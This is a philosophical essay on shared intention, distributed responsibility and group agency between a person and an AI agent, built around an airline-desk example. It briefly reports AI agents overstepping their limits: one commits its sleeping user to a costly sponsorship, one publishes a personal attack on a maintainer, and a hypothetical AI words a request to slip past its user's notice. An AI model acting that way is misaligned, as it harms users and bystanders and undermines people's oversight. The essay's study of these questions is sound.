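Two people who both intend to paint a house don't yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Today's AI agents produce many plans, and these often fail to mesh with the user's. Yao discusses a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he couldn't pay.

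One mismatch doesn't prove that nothing was shared. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig imagines Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand each other about where Jake will start. They still paint the house together. How an agent responds when it discovers a mismatch is more revealing. If Ana's AI finds her promise to the family in her messages and looks for a way to seat the sick passengers without reassigning those three seats, it is acting like a partner who wants the plans to mesh. It is not acting like one if it reassigns the seats anyway, even if it politely explains why.

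Acting by way of the other's intention also rules out trickery. An AI that words a request so that Ana approves it without noticing whose seats are involved isn't acting with her. Ana also isn't acting with the AI if she enters a false diagnosis for her brother to get him past its rule.

### Persistence, openness and response

Bratman gives several reasons why two people's intentions might depend on each other. The trip might be no fun alone, each might need the other's help to board the plane, or they might have exchanged promises. With an AI agent, the dependence is mostly one-way. If Ana cancels the job, the AI should stop, but if the AI crashes, Ana will carry on by hand as well as she can. Even the AI's dependence on its user isn't guaranteed. Yao describes personal agents, such as OpenClaw, that run on a schedule and keep their memory between sessions, so one of these could keep pursuing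 a goal that its user has abandoned without telling it.

Ludwig argues that shared intention doesn't require this interdependence, and he seems to be right. Two parents carrying their child out of a burning house might each be determined to keep carrying her alone if the other ran away, but they are plainly carrying her out together.

Ludwig would also drop the requirement of common knowledge, but others think this requirement excludes AI altogether. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, adopt Sebastian Rödl's view that joint action requires "consciousness of consciousness", in which each partner is aware of the other's awareness of what they are doing. They hold that AI lacks consciousness and that even a perfect model of human minds wouldn't make it conscious. Their main example is a playwright who replaces an actor with a tool that reads the script aloud. This is a poor test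 case because such a tool has no plan for the play, conscious or otherwise.

If Rödl is right, we would first have to find out whether an AI is conscious. But Bratman requires only that each partner be able to know the relevant facts from the evidence. A plan on Ana's screen and a log of what each of them has done could provide much of that evidence, provided that the AI is following that plan.

AI agents are sometimes better than their users at responding in action. According to Yao, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it minimal prompts and hadn't read the post before it appeared. The operator wasn't responding to the agent, whatever it intended. Ana is in a similar position for the few minutes she is on the phone. A joint action can continue without contact,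 as in Ludwig's example of saboteurs who agree not to contact each other during a mission. But the saboteurs have presumably settled on a plan beforehand, which Ana and her AI never did.

The best reason to doubt that a person and an AI can share an intention is still that the AI may not intend that "we" act together. Engineers can make an agent more responsive and its plans easier to inspect, but even a very responsive agent with a perfectly open plan might aim only at the result.

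### What partners can demand of each other

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together can demand of each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Unlike a bystander, Marta is in a position to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping. If José wants to go home, he needs her agreement, unless they had an understanding that either could leave at will.

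Gilbert explains this by *joint commitment*. People create one by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, and normally none of them can cancel it alone. They act together when each acts in light of their joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", which means roughly that their combined behaviour should emulate that of a single agent who endorses the goal. Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* similarly defines a shared intention as a joint commitment to intend something as a body.

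The resulting obligations aren't moral. Two robbers can have the standing to make demands of each other that neither should make or obey. The partners' private goals don't matter much. Marta may plan to cut the trip to the bank short by starting a quarrel halfway, and José by complaining about his knee, but Gilbert thinks they still have the collective goal of getting there. On Bratman's account, they have no shared intention, because neither intends that they arrive.

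Gilbert's account doesn't require us to ask what an AI privately aims at, and an AI can certainly produce the words "ready when you are". But if Ana and the AI were jointly committed to running the desk, it could properly rebuke her for leaving early, and she would need its agreement to stop. Almost nobody treats an AI this way. Gilbert does allow for special understandings, and perhaps every user has an understanding with her AI that she may leave whenever she likes. But if she may also change the goal and switch the AI off without answering to it, she owes it little. Köhler adds that only moral agents can have obligations of Gilbert's kind, because people who fail to meet them are open to much the same criticism as people who break moral obligations.

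Bratman agrees that partners often owe each other something, but he thinks this takes a separate moral argument, which won't always succeed. It may fail if one partner coerced or deceived the other. It may also fail if the members of a string quartet have all read Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of self-interest, and announced that they accept no obligations. They can still play together. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, also offer counterexamples to Gilbert's view as a whole. Bratman seems right about the quartet, since its members listen and adjust to each other as well as any other players do. But the standing to complain is a large part of what we want from human partners, and it is absent between Ana and her AI.

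### Acting together without a shared intention

In *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, Salomone-Sehr (2023) argues that people can act together without a shared intention, as long as a common plan explains why their activities all conform to it. The dancers in a ballet company may each care only about their own part, and a vain one might be glad if the others didn't turn up. But they still perform together, because a choreographer designed the dance and gave each of them a role. Two people who happen to pick up litter on the same beach on the same day aren't acting together, because no common plan explains why their efforts coincide.

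The account counts even some coerced actions as shared. On this view, British prisoners of war and Japanese troops built the bridge over the River Kwai together, because the prisoners used their own agency in carrying out the plan. But if I tie you up and drive you to New York, we haven't gone there together, because your agency wasn't involved.

Salomone-Sehr doesn't discuss AI agents, but Ana's desk would easily pass this test if the AI is an agent. Suppose the airline's evacuation plan assigns some jobs to Ana and others to the software. The plan then explains why their work fits together, whatever either intends about the other.

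But less follows from acting together when it requires less. A dancer who wouldn't help his partner if she fell would still be performing with her. If Ana and the AI act together only in this way, doing so gives neither of them a reason to help the other.

### Partners or instruments?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that machines collaborate with the people who supervise them. A self-driving car pursues a goal, obeys traffic rules, and defers to someone who can take over or update it. It can't defend its conduct or respond to criticism, so it isn't a responsible agent. Nyholm compares it to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if her father tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, she is serving his goal, so they are collaborating even though she does most of the work.

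The car also serves other people's goals, so Nyholm thinks that after a crash we should ask which of its human collaborators is responsible. Similarly, if an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible even if the child carries the gun.

Köhler accepted the supervision and agreed about who is responsible, but denied the collaboration. His argument runs as follows:

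1. Current AI systems, such as self-driving cars, are agents, but not moral agents, and they act under human supervision.
2. Two agents act together only if they share an intention.
3. Gilbert's account would exclude these systems because they aren't moral agents, and Searle's because it treats shared intention as a basic biological phenomenon. Bratman's account therefore gives Nyholm his best chance.
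4. On that account, each agent must intend that they do the thing together.
5. A supervised car can do its job without this. It can intend to drive to the destination while the passenger intends to use it to get home.
6. So supervision isn't enough for acting together.
7. In the near future, most AI will only have to perform a service for people, so most of it won't act together with them either.

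Nyholm could object that Bratman had equals in mind, whereas a supervisor and a machine form a hierarchy. Köhler replies with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's version of the account, in which the person in charge intends her subordinate to adopt her orders as part of his plans, and the subordinate intends to do so. But both must still intend that they act together, and the car does not meet that condition, for the same reason as before.

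The claims about which systems are moral agents and what most AI will have to do concerned the technology of 2020 and its near future, but the point that a machine can be supervised without being a partner applies to any technology. That point assumes that Bratman's conditions are necessary. Köhler states them with an "if and only if", but Bratman claims only that they are sufficient. Köhler also calls it common ground that acting together requires a shared intention. That was too strong even in 2020, since Salomone-Sehr lists several earlier dissenters, including Shapiro. If the dissenters are right, a car and its passenger might act together, but only in the undemanding way that the vain dancers do.

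The prediction is more dated. A car only has to get its passenger home, but an AI agent that spends a week on a project with someone has to keep track of what the two of them have decided and where the person has changed her mind. It might do this better if it intended that they finish the project together. Köhler didn't deny that an AI could meet Bratman's conditions, and he left open what kind of architecture this would take. We can't infer that today's agents meet them just because it would be useful if they did.

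Köhler argues instead that people use AI as an instrument, as they use horses for travel and dogs to find drugs. There are already norms for this. Someone who sells police dogs has to train them well and warn buyers about the risks, and a handler has to keep the dog from harming bystanders. If a bystander faces a five percent chance of injury, it makes no moral difference whether the risk comes from a dog or from an unpredictable machine. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, any resulting harm is an accident and nobody is responsible for it.

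This is a good account of who is responsible for a crash, and it works without a theory of shared intention. But it doesn't show that people never act together with AI, because a person can use someone and act with them at the same time. When a surgeon uses a trainee to hold an incision open, the two are still operating together. Köhler says the adult in the bank robbery uses the child as an instrument. That may be true, but the child may also intend that they rob the bank.

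Nyholm's account covers only machines that people can control, or at least stop or update. If Ana's AI can override her lock on a seat, it is only partly under her supervision, though the airline may still be able to shut it down.

### Two agents and no third

If Ana and her AI do share an intention to fill the last flight, that affects what each of them has reason to do. Bratman argues that if we are travelling together and I know you need help with your luggage, I am under rational pressure to help, because what I intend includes your taking part. I am also under pressure not to get in your way. Likewise, if the AI can't read a handwritten medical note, Ana should type it in.

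Ana faces some of this pressure with an instrument too, since she has to plug in her laptop when the battery is low. But she doesn't intend to act by way of the laptop's intentions. If she does intend to act by way of the AI's intentions, she can't trick it or work around it whenever that is convenient without undermining her own intention.

None of these authors discusses whether such reasons are agent-relative, but they appear to be. The principle would be that each agent should help its own partner in what they are doing together. The clerk at the next desk isn't the AI's partner, so he has no such reason to type in the note, even if he would also like to see the flight full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stroud's related proposal that people who act together have a moral permission that can override or weaken their obligations to outsiders. It is doubtful that Ana would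 have this permission with an AI partner, especially if the permission exists because letting a partner down wrongs the partner.

Bratman's pressures are also weaker than moral reasons. They come from the norms of rational planning, and Ana can escape them by giving up the intention. If she planned to quietly give her brother the open seat, the AI would be under some pressure to fit its plans to hers or settle the matter with her, but that pressure wouldn't make the favour right.

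Ana's promise to the family is a better case. Sharing an intention with Ana doesn't make the promise the AI's own. But the AI would still have a reason to protect the three seats, because Ana has planned around them and the AI intends their plans to mesh. Without a shared intention, the promise might be irrelevant under the AI's rule about medical need. Ana would also have a reason to take that rule seriously. Bratman thinks a shared intention gives partners a framework for bargaining and deliberating together, and Ana and the AI could use it to decide what to do about the seats.

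All of these reasons belong either to Ana or to the AI. If x is the pair, "x helps x's partner" gives it nothing to do, since the pair has no partner. We should expect this on Bratman's account, which aims to explain acting together without anything fundamentally different from individuals and their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ludwig's proposal to read sentences like "We filled the flight" as being about one event with more than one agent, rather than about a single thing called "we". Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, discusses a bolder option, on which a single intention has two or more subjects, who share it in the sense that siblings share a parent. Even this doesn't require an agent beyond those subjects.

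Gilbert comes closer to giving the pair a reason of its own. She says that the parties to a joint commitment ought to do something collectively, and that they are subject to this demand "as one". If Ana and the AI could be jointly committed, perhaps the pair ought to fill the flight. But the parties only have to emulate a single endorser of the goal, which two people can do without becoming one. Each also owes it to the other to do her part.

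A person can also belong to a larger agent without acting together with its other members. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, the United States funds physics to win the space race, and a graduate student takes the money because he wants a career and has a mortgage. If the country is an agent, he is part of it, but he doesn't care about the race. So whether Ana and her AI share an intention is a separate question from whether they make up a group agent with judgements of its own.

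## Can a network of people and machines do right or wrong as a whole?

Ana's AI may not have the kind of intentions it would need to share an intention with her. The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids this problem with a theory of moral action that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. His theory can therefore apply to a whole network of people and machines, such as Ana, her AI, the airline's other software and the staff at the gate.

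### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, begin with what an observer can see. They call a set of observable features a *level of abstraction*. When a collector, a mechanic and an insurer discuss the same car, the collector may consider who has owned it, the mechanic its engine, and the insurer the cost of its spare parts. All of them can be right about the car, each at a different level. Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent also depends on the level, and they give three criteria:

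- It is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other.
- It is *autonomous* if it can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- It is *adaptable* if its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. To make a move, someone draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, they remove a bead for each move Menace made, and after a draw or a win they add more beads of the same colours. Over many games, these changes eventually stop Menace from losing.

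| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the rules for moving them | Yes | Yes | No |

Menace is therefore an agent only for someone who watches many games without looking inside the boxes. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps notes on its user, the user sees it learn, while an engineer who can read the notes and the code sees it follow fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is appropriate for commercial software, because users can't read the code. But it would be odd if a company could stop its product from being an agent by publishing the code.

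On this account, an agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. This is much weaker than the usual sense, because the agent doesn't have to recognise or respond to moral reasons. Floridi and Sanders imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W, who both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but an observer at this level can't tell which is which, so both count as moral agents.

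To judge such an agent, we choose a function of the observable variables and a maximum acceptable value, the *tolerance*. For an email filter, the function might be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If its users set the tolerance at 2%, the filter is good if it misfiles no more than 2% of messages and bad otherwise. Floridi calls this approach *mindless morality*, though people still have to use moral judgement to set the tolerance.

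Floridi and Sanders also count organisations as moral agents. They don't discuss a pair like Ana and her AI, but the pair would easily qualify. Suppose an observer sees only the waiting list the desk receives and the boarding list it sends out. The desk responds to new names, reorders the list between messages, and changes its methods after a bad night. If the tolerance is one seriously ill passenger left behind, the desk is a bad agent on a night when it leaves two behind.

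But an observer who can also see into the office will find two agents there. Floridi and Sanders hold that the choice between levels of abstraction isn't arbitrary, because some suit a given purpose better than others. An official deciding whether to send another plane can treat the desk as one agent, but the family that wants to know who promised it three seats needs a level at which Ana is visible.

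### Small acts that add up

*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) extended the approach to cases in which several agents' interactions are each morally neutral or negligible but add up to something good or bad. Floridi calls this *distributed morality* and compares it to distributed knowledge. Suppose A knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and B knows only that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from their combined knowledge. Floridi attributes this knowledge to a "supra-agent" made up of A and B.

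Ana's desk could easily be in this position. The AI knows that it is about to reassign row 14, and Ana knows that she promised row 14 to the family. Together, these facts mean that the family is about to lose its seats, but neither Ana nor the AI will realise this until one of them tells the other. It doesn't help the family to say that the desk as a whole already knows.

Most of Floridi's own examples have good results. In one, the Co-operative Bank in Britain issued credit cards linked to charities. The charity received £15 for each new account, £2.50 more if the customer used it within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. A customer who used the card promptly and spent £1,000 a year for 13 years would raise £50, mostly without noticing. Between 1994 and 2007, the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million, as much as 60,000 such customers would have raised.

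As an example of a bad result, suppose the last flight from Ana's airport can leave at most ten minutes late before the airport closes. Five parties each carry out a sensible check.

| Who | Check | Delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Phones families to confirm their names | 3 |
| Ana's AI | Verifies every boarding pass again | 4 |
| The airline's server | Compares the passenger list with an older copy | 2 |
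| The gate staff | Count the passengers twice | 3 |
| The baggage system | Rescans the bags | 3 |
| Total | | 15 |

Each check takes well under the ten-minute threshold, but together they take fifteen minutes and strand everyone on board. No single party could have prevented this by skipping its check, since the delay would have been eleven minutes even without the AI's four-minute check. Any two parties could have prevented it by both skipping theirs.

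Floridi evaluates such a result from the perspective of those it affects. The passengers are stranded, which is bad for them even though everybody meant well. He chooses this perspective because some networks may be entirely mindless, so talk of their motives would be a metaphor.

Thresholds also explain why some bad behaviour does no harm. A driver who speeds on a motorway usually gets home without an accident, partly because the system around him can absorb his mistake. Floridi still considers him irresponsible, because he has no right to rely on this and the system would collapse if everyone did.

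A network can be set up so that good contributions add up more easily and bad ones less easily. Floridi uses the term *infraethics* for the expectations, attitudes and practices that help with this, such as trust, privacy and transparency, and he thinks technology can help too. None of these is necessarily good in itself, since a society of Nazi fanatics might have a very high level of trust. At Ana's airport, a shared display of the total delay would be useful infraethics, because each party could see when no time was left for another check.

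### Making everyone responsible

Nobody intended to strand the passengers, so nobody is responsible under a theory that requires bad intentions. Floridi (2016) explains why in *Faultless responsibility*. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob means to cause another, and together they cause a third, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause it. Floridi's solution is to hold people responsible without requiring fault.

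Floridi's model is a neural network, in which layers of simple connected units turn an input into an output. The agents are the units, their history and circumstances are the input, and the distributed action is the output. To be part of the network, an agent has to regulate its own behaviour to some extent, interact with others and learn from doing so. Floridi thinks most people and some artificial agents meet these conditions. The baggage system probably doesn't if it only runs a fixed program, in which case the people who maintain it would take its place in the network.

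The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the distributed action, here the stranding of the passengers.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and maximally responsible for it, by default.
4. Correct the outcome, for example by having Ana stop her phone calls and the AI check only the passes that have changed.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable, which here means a delay of no more than ten minutes.

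In the third step, each of the five parties receives full responsibility, not a fifth of it. So blaming the gate staff more doesn't mean blaming Ana less. Participants in the experiments on shared blame, by contrast, tended to blame one party less when they blamed the other more. Floridi compares this step to *strict liability* in law, under which someone can be liable for damage without having been negligent. The law often applies it to people who keep animals or make defective products.

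An agent can escape some or all of this responsibility. Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court held three cyclists fully responsible for breaking a rule that allowed only two to ride side by side, because any of them could easily have put things right. Another law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the other three. Floridi also allows for partial responsibility, in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the outcome.

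The comparison with neural networks supports the exceptions better than the default. When engineers train a network by *back propagation*, they calculate how much each connection contributed to the error and adjust it accordingly, rather than treating all the connections as equally at fault. But Floridi's default of equal responsibility is much simpler, and it has the advantage that nobody can wait for an investigation to clear them before they start being careful.

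The main purpose of the scheme is prevention. If everyone knows that they will all be responsible, and knows that the others know it too, they have a reason to restrain themselves and each other, so the fifth step may never be necessary. This suits the stranded flight well, because nobody could have saved it alone. Ana has more reason to give up her phone calls if she can expect at least one of the others to skip a check too.

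Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. He answers that some situations are tragic, and people do become responsible through bad luck. In other situations, a public announcement gives everyone fair warning. Dutch cyclists, for example, know that all three of them will be punished. But if nobody has told Ana about the scheme, only the answer about bad luck applies to her.

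He also worries about excessive caution. Careful cyclists might stop riding in pairs in case a reckless one joins them, and people might refuse to join useful networks. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks and extra responsibility for anyone who behaves recklessly. The airport has another problem, because all five delays were precautions. Staff who fear being fully responsible for any mistake may well add a sixth check, so they would need to know that a late departure also counts as a mistake.

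### Is this accountability without agency?

Many philosophers think Floridi and Sanders stretch the idea of a moral agent too far. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma argues that being a moral agent means being accountable for what one does, which requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. The agent has to understand moral concepts and basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks this probably requires consciousness, because it is irrational to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz similarly argues that algorithms can't be autonomous or accountable because they lack sentience.

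Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone or something that it can help or harm.

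Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions but can't meet the first, because an intention to act comes from an agent's freedom. She also rejects the idea that we may choose any level of abstraction when asking about moral agency. In her view, a level that leaves out the people who design and use a machine isn't relevant, because the machine operates only as part of their activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a practical worry that if we treat the computer as the agent, we may forget to ask who should make amends for the harm. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, applying the same levels to show differences between people and computers.

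Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold an app, but they argue that we can identify the source of something good or evil without holding it responsible. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, though for the dog it is only a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying hard to avoid both. They call the source of good or evil "accountable" and keep "responsible" for agents with the right mental states. If an artificial agent causes harm, they propose modifying, isolating or deleting it, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file.

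Much of the dispute with Himma is about words, since he uses "accountable" to mean "morally responsible", and neither side thinks today's software is morally responsible. But the reply doesn't explain why the source of a harm should count as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders say that re-engineering a program is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river that floods. Unlike a river, a program learns, which is a good reason to retrain it, but its conduct is still no more right or wrong than the river's flooding. Brey's category of moral factors is enough to describe the software's part in stranding the flight.

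The 2016 paper has a better answer to the worry about making amends. In 2004, Floridi and Sanders hoped that recognising artificial agents would make us less inclined to insist on finding a responsible human. Under faultless responsibility, every human who helped to cause the harm is responsible from the start, so Ana can't avoid responsibility by blaming her AI, nor can the airline by blaming Ana.

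But in the 2016 paper, Floridi also doesn't hold the network itself responsible. He notes that strict liability led to the criminal liability of corporations, and says he doesn't intend a similar shift. The responsibility is "theirs", meaning the agents', not "its". On his theory, a network can do something bad as a whole, in the sense that its combined activity makes things worse for someone. It doesn't follow that the network has violated a requirement addressed to it.

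### What happens to promises

Floridi doesn't discuss agent-relative reasons in these papers, but his theory makes it hard for a network to have any. Suppose the AI gives the family's three seats to sicker passengers while Ana is on the phone, and we evaluate outcomes by how much medical need the flight meets. His theory then implies that the network has done well and that each agent in it deserves praise, including Ana, even though she still owes the family an apology.

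Floridi could avoid that verdict by counting a broken promise as a seriously bad outcome, since he leaves open which outcomes are better. But the theory would then give everyone the common aim of having fewer broken promises, so Sylvia would have to give up the last cab, which the constraint on promise-breaking forbids.

Trust belongs to infraethics, so Floridi can also say that an airport works better when passengers can rely on what its staff tell them. That gives everyone a reason to help Ana keep her word, but the reason depends on the effect on trust. If the family would never find out that Ana could have saved their seats, breaking the promise might not damage trust, yet they would still have a complaint.

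The theory can use agent-relative rules. Under the Dutch rule, each cyclist must avoid being one of three riding abreast, but he doesn't have to stop others from doing it. But the rule applies to each cyclist, not to the row as a whole, and on Floridi's approach it is justified because it makes the roads safer. If some other rule worked better, there would be no reason to keep this one. Partiality is even harder to fit in, because Ana's brother counts in the evaluation as a healthy man on a waiting list, and the network has no family tie to him that could give it a reason to favor him.

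Another problem is that Floridi's procedure starts with an outcome and traces its causes, so different outcomes have different networks. The five parties that stranded Monday's passengers may not be the ones that strand Tuesday's, if the gate staff have gone home and the airline has replaced its server. This makes promises as hard to explain as they were on Hanson's view, because a network we identify only afterwards, by its effects, can't have promised anyone anything beforehand.

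Constraints raise a related difficulty. If Ana's desk keeps its promise and two other desks have to break theirs as a result, all three desks helped to cause the broken promises and so belong to the same network. That leaves no agents outside the network whose promises it could be refusing to protect. To have a constraint of its own, Ana's desk would need boundaries that don't change with each outcome, and some way to commit itself in advance.

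## Can a person and an AI form a group agent with its own judgements?

A court is a group agent. Unlike Floridi's networks, it has a stable boundary and a way to commit itself in advance. It decides cases by a procedure its judges follow, and its rulings still stand after those judges retire. A person and an AI might be able to form a very small group agent.

### What makes something an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an agent, building on *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with Philip Pettit. An agent needs representations that encode its beliefs, motivations that encode its aims, and the capacity to act on both. These conditions are much like Köhler's test, which AlphaGo Zero passed.

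Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. Moral agency takes more than this, but the conditions for agency don't require consciousness or a particular physical makeup. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence, with social hardware in place of electronics.

People can act together without forming a group agent. List says that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share an intention. He thinks we have reason to believe in a group agent only if we can't explain what a group does without attributing beliefs and aims to it. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, but nobody needs to attribute aims to pedestrians as a group just because they happen to be on the same street.

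This test is hard for a pair to pass. If Ana wants a sandwich and her AI orders one, her wish and the AI's compliance explain everything that happened. We would have better reason to believe in a third agent if the pair acted on a judgement that neither member held.

### How a pair can believe what neither member believes

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these three claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on the claims and derives its decision from the results, it will accept the sacrifice.

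Majority voting can't have this effect in a pair, because a majority of two must include both members. But a pair can divide up the questions. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes a "distributed premise-based procedure", in which different specialists settle different premises and the group derives its conclusion from their answers. List was writing about groups of people, but Ana and her AI could use the same procedure.

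Suppose an ambulance is bringing a patient to the airport, and the desk has to decide whether to hold a plane for him. Its rule is to hold the plane if and only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- P: Will the ambulance reach the gate by nine?
- Q: If the plane leaves at nine, can it land before the other airport closes?

Ana settles P because she has the driver on the phone, and the AI settles Q because it has the flight data. Each answers yes to its own question but thinks the other's answer is wrong. Ana has seen many planes arrive late on this route, and the AI's traffic data suggest that the driver is too optimistic.

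| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own view | Yes | No | No |
| The AI's own view | No | Yes | No |
| The desk | Yes, from Ana | Yes, from the AI | Yes |

So the desk holds the plane, though both its members think this is a mistake. If they had swapped questions, each would have answered no and the plane would have left. List warns that the results of such procedures depend on who specialises in what.

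Ana and the AI could avoid this result by changing their minds. If Ana trusted the AI's answer about the flight more than her own experience, she would come to believe Q, and so would also believe P and Q. The example works only if the members keep their own views but still follow the rule. Doing so isn't necessarily foolish, because Ana might think that the AI is wrong tonight but that the desk makes fewer mistakes over a year if she leaves flight times to the AI.

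The desk's judgement comes from Ana's and the AI's judgements and the rule that combines them. List and Pettit explain in *Group agency and supervenience* that a group's judgements can depend on its members' judgements taken as a set without depending on them one proposition at a time. Ana's and the AI's views on "P and Q" would mislead us about the desk's judgement, but we could predict it exactly from their separate views on P and on Q if we also knew the rule.

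Estimates can diverge in the same way. Suppose Ana expects two more planes with 100 seats each, and the AI expects four with 50 seats each, so both expect 200 seats. If the desk averages their estimates of planes and of seats per plane, it will plan for three planes with 75 seats each, or 225 seats. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give a larger example with three economic experts. The experts' average estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but the average of their GDP estimates is about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List note that such problems also arise when someone combines the inputs of several AI agents.

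### Why combining answers isn't enough

Two people and a spreadsheet that joins their answers with "and" aren't an agent. Pettit describes a more demanding way for a group to form judgements. Over time, a group's earlier judgements begin to determine what it should say about new questions. Its members can then keep voting on their own views and risk making the group contradict itself, or they can keep the group's views consistent, even where that means overriding their own. Pettit calls the second policy *collectivising reason*, and he thinks groups that adopt it deserve to count as agents.

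Suppose the other airport rings Ana to ask whether it should expect her plane tonight. Ana doubts that the plane will get there in time. But the desk is holding the plane on the assumption that it will, so if she answers for the desk, she has to say yes or reopen the question with the AI. The AI has to do the same when it answers for the desk, so it has to check the desk's earlier decisions as well as its own latest calculation. If Ana and the AI each say what they think, the desk will tell one airport that the plane is coming and another that it isn't.

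The desk also has to give its members unequal roles. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions can always give complete and consistent results while meeting three conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It treats every question in the same way, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question.

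The theorem applies to any group of two or more. Ana's desk avoids the result by giving up the second and third conditions, since only Ana's views count on P, only the AI's count on Q, and the rest follows logically. List reports that if a group gives up only equal weight, the only procedure left is dictatorship, in which the group's judgements are always those of the same member. A pair in which the person approves everything the AI proposes is a dictatorship in this sense, even if the person is officially in charge.

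The division of labour can also fail because the members misunderstand it. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) mentions diagnostic blind spots that arise when a clinical team misjudges which of its human or machine members is responsible for which judgement. If Ana believes that the AI is checking on the ambulance, but the AI's instructions assign that task to her, the desk has no judgement about P.

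### When the members' attitudes don't settle the matter

In the ambulance case, Ana's and the AI's answers settle what the desk thinks, given its rule. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, argue that a collective's attitudes can depend on much more than this. Two of their cases come from the philosopher Brian Epstein. In one, the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transport Authority can set subway fares only when an official who isn't on the board has gavelled it into session. If he hasn't, its members may all agree to raise fares, and even believe they have raised them, but the board has decided nothing. In the other, a group of shareholders votes by number of shares, so its decisions depend on how many shares each member owns as well as on what the members think.

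List and Pettit can reply to the shareholder case that members of differently organised groups will also differ in how they are disposed to count votes, so the difference in organisation shows up in the members. But this reply doesn't help with the transport board, because the official with the gavel isn't a member. Brouwer and colleagues add the case of a company that hires a law firm to deal with its legal troubles. The position the firm takes on the company's behalf is the company's position, even if it is so technical that nobody at the company understands it.

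Attitudes can also come from machines. An electricity company's belief about how much a customer owes is in its accounting system, not in anyone's head. At an airport, a camera may recognise a shape as dangerous and raise the alarm, and a safety door may close by itself. Brouwer and colleagues count the door's closing as an intentional action of airport security because it plays that role in the whole system, even though the door itself intends nothing. They call this *hybrid collective intentionality*. In their most extreme example, Starbucks gradually replaces its staff with software and robots that make the same decisions, until no people are left. If the company behaves just as before, they see no reason to stop saying that it wants to expand into Namibia.

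Brouwer and colleagues don't rule out treating all these devices as extensions of the people nearby instead, but they think this would be "somewhat chauvinistic" as a general policy. If a person who answered Q would count as a member of Ana's desk, an AI that does the same job should too, unless there is a further reason to treat it differently.

Their theory has a low threshold for what can contribute to a collective. An agent is collective if its agency comes from interacting elements, at least some of which are agents whose agency matters to the explanation. A woman and her smoke alarm might almost qualify, since the alarm detects a fire and she runs out of the house. But List's test rules the pair out, because we can explain what she did by saying that she heard the alarm and wanted to escape the fire.

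### The ideal interpreter

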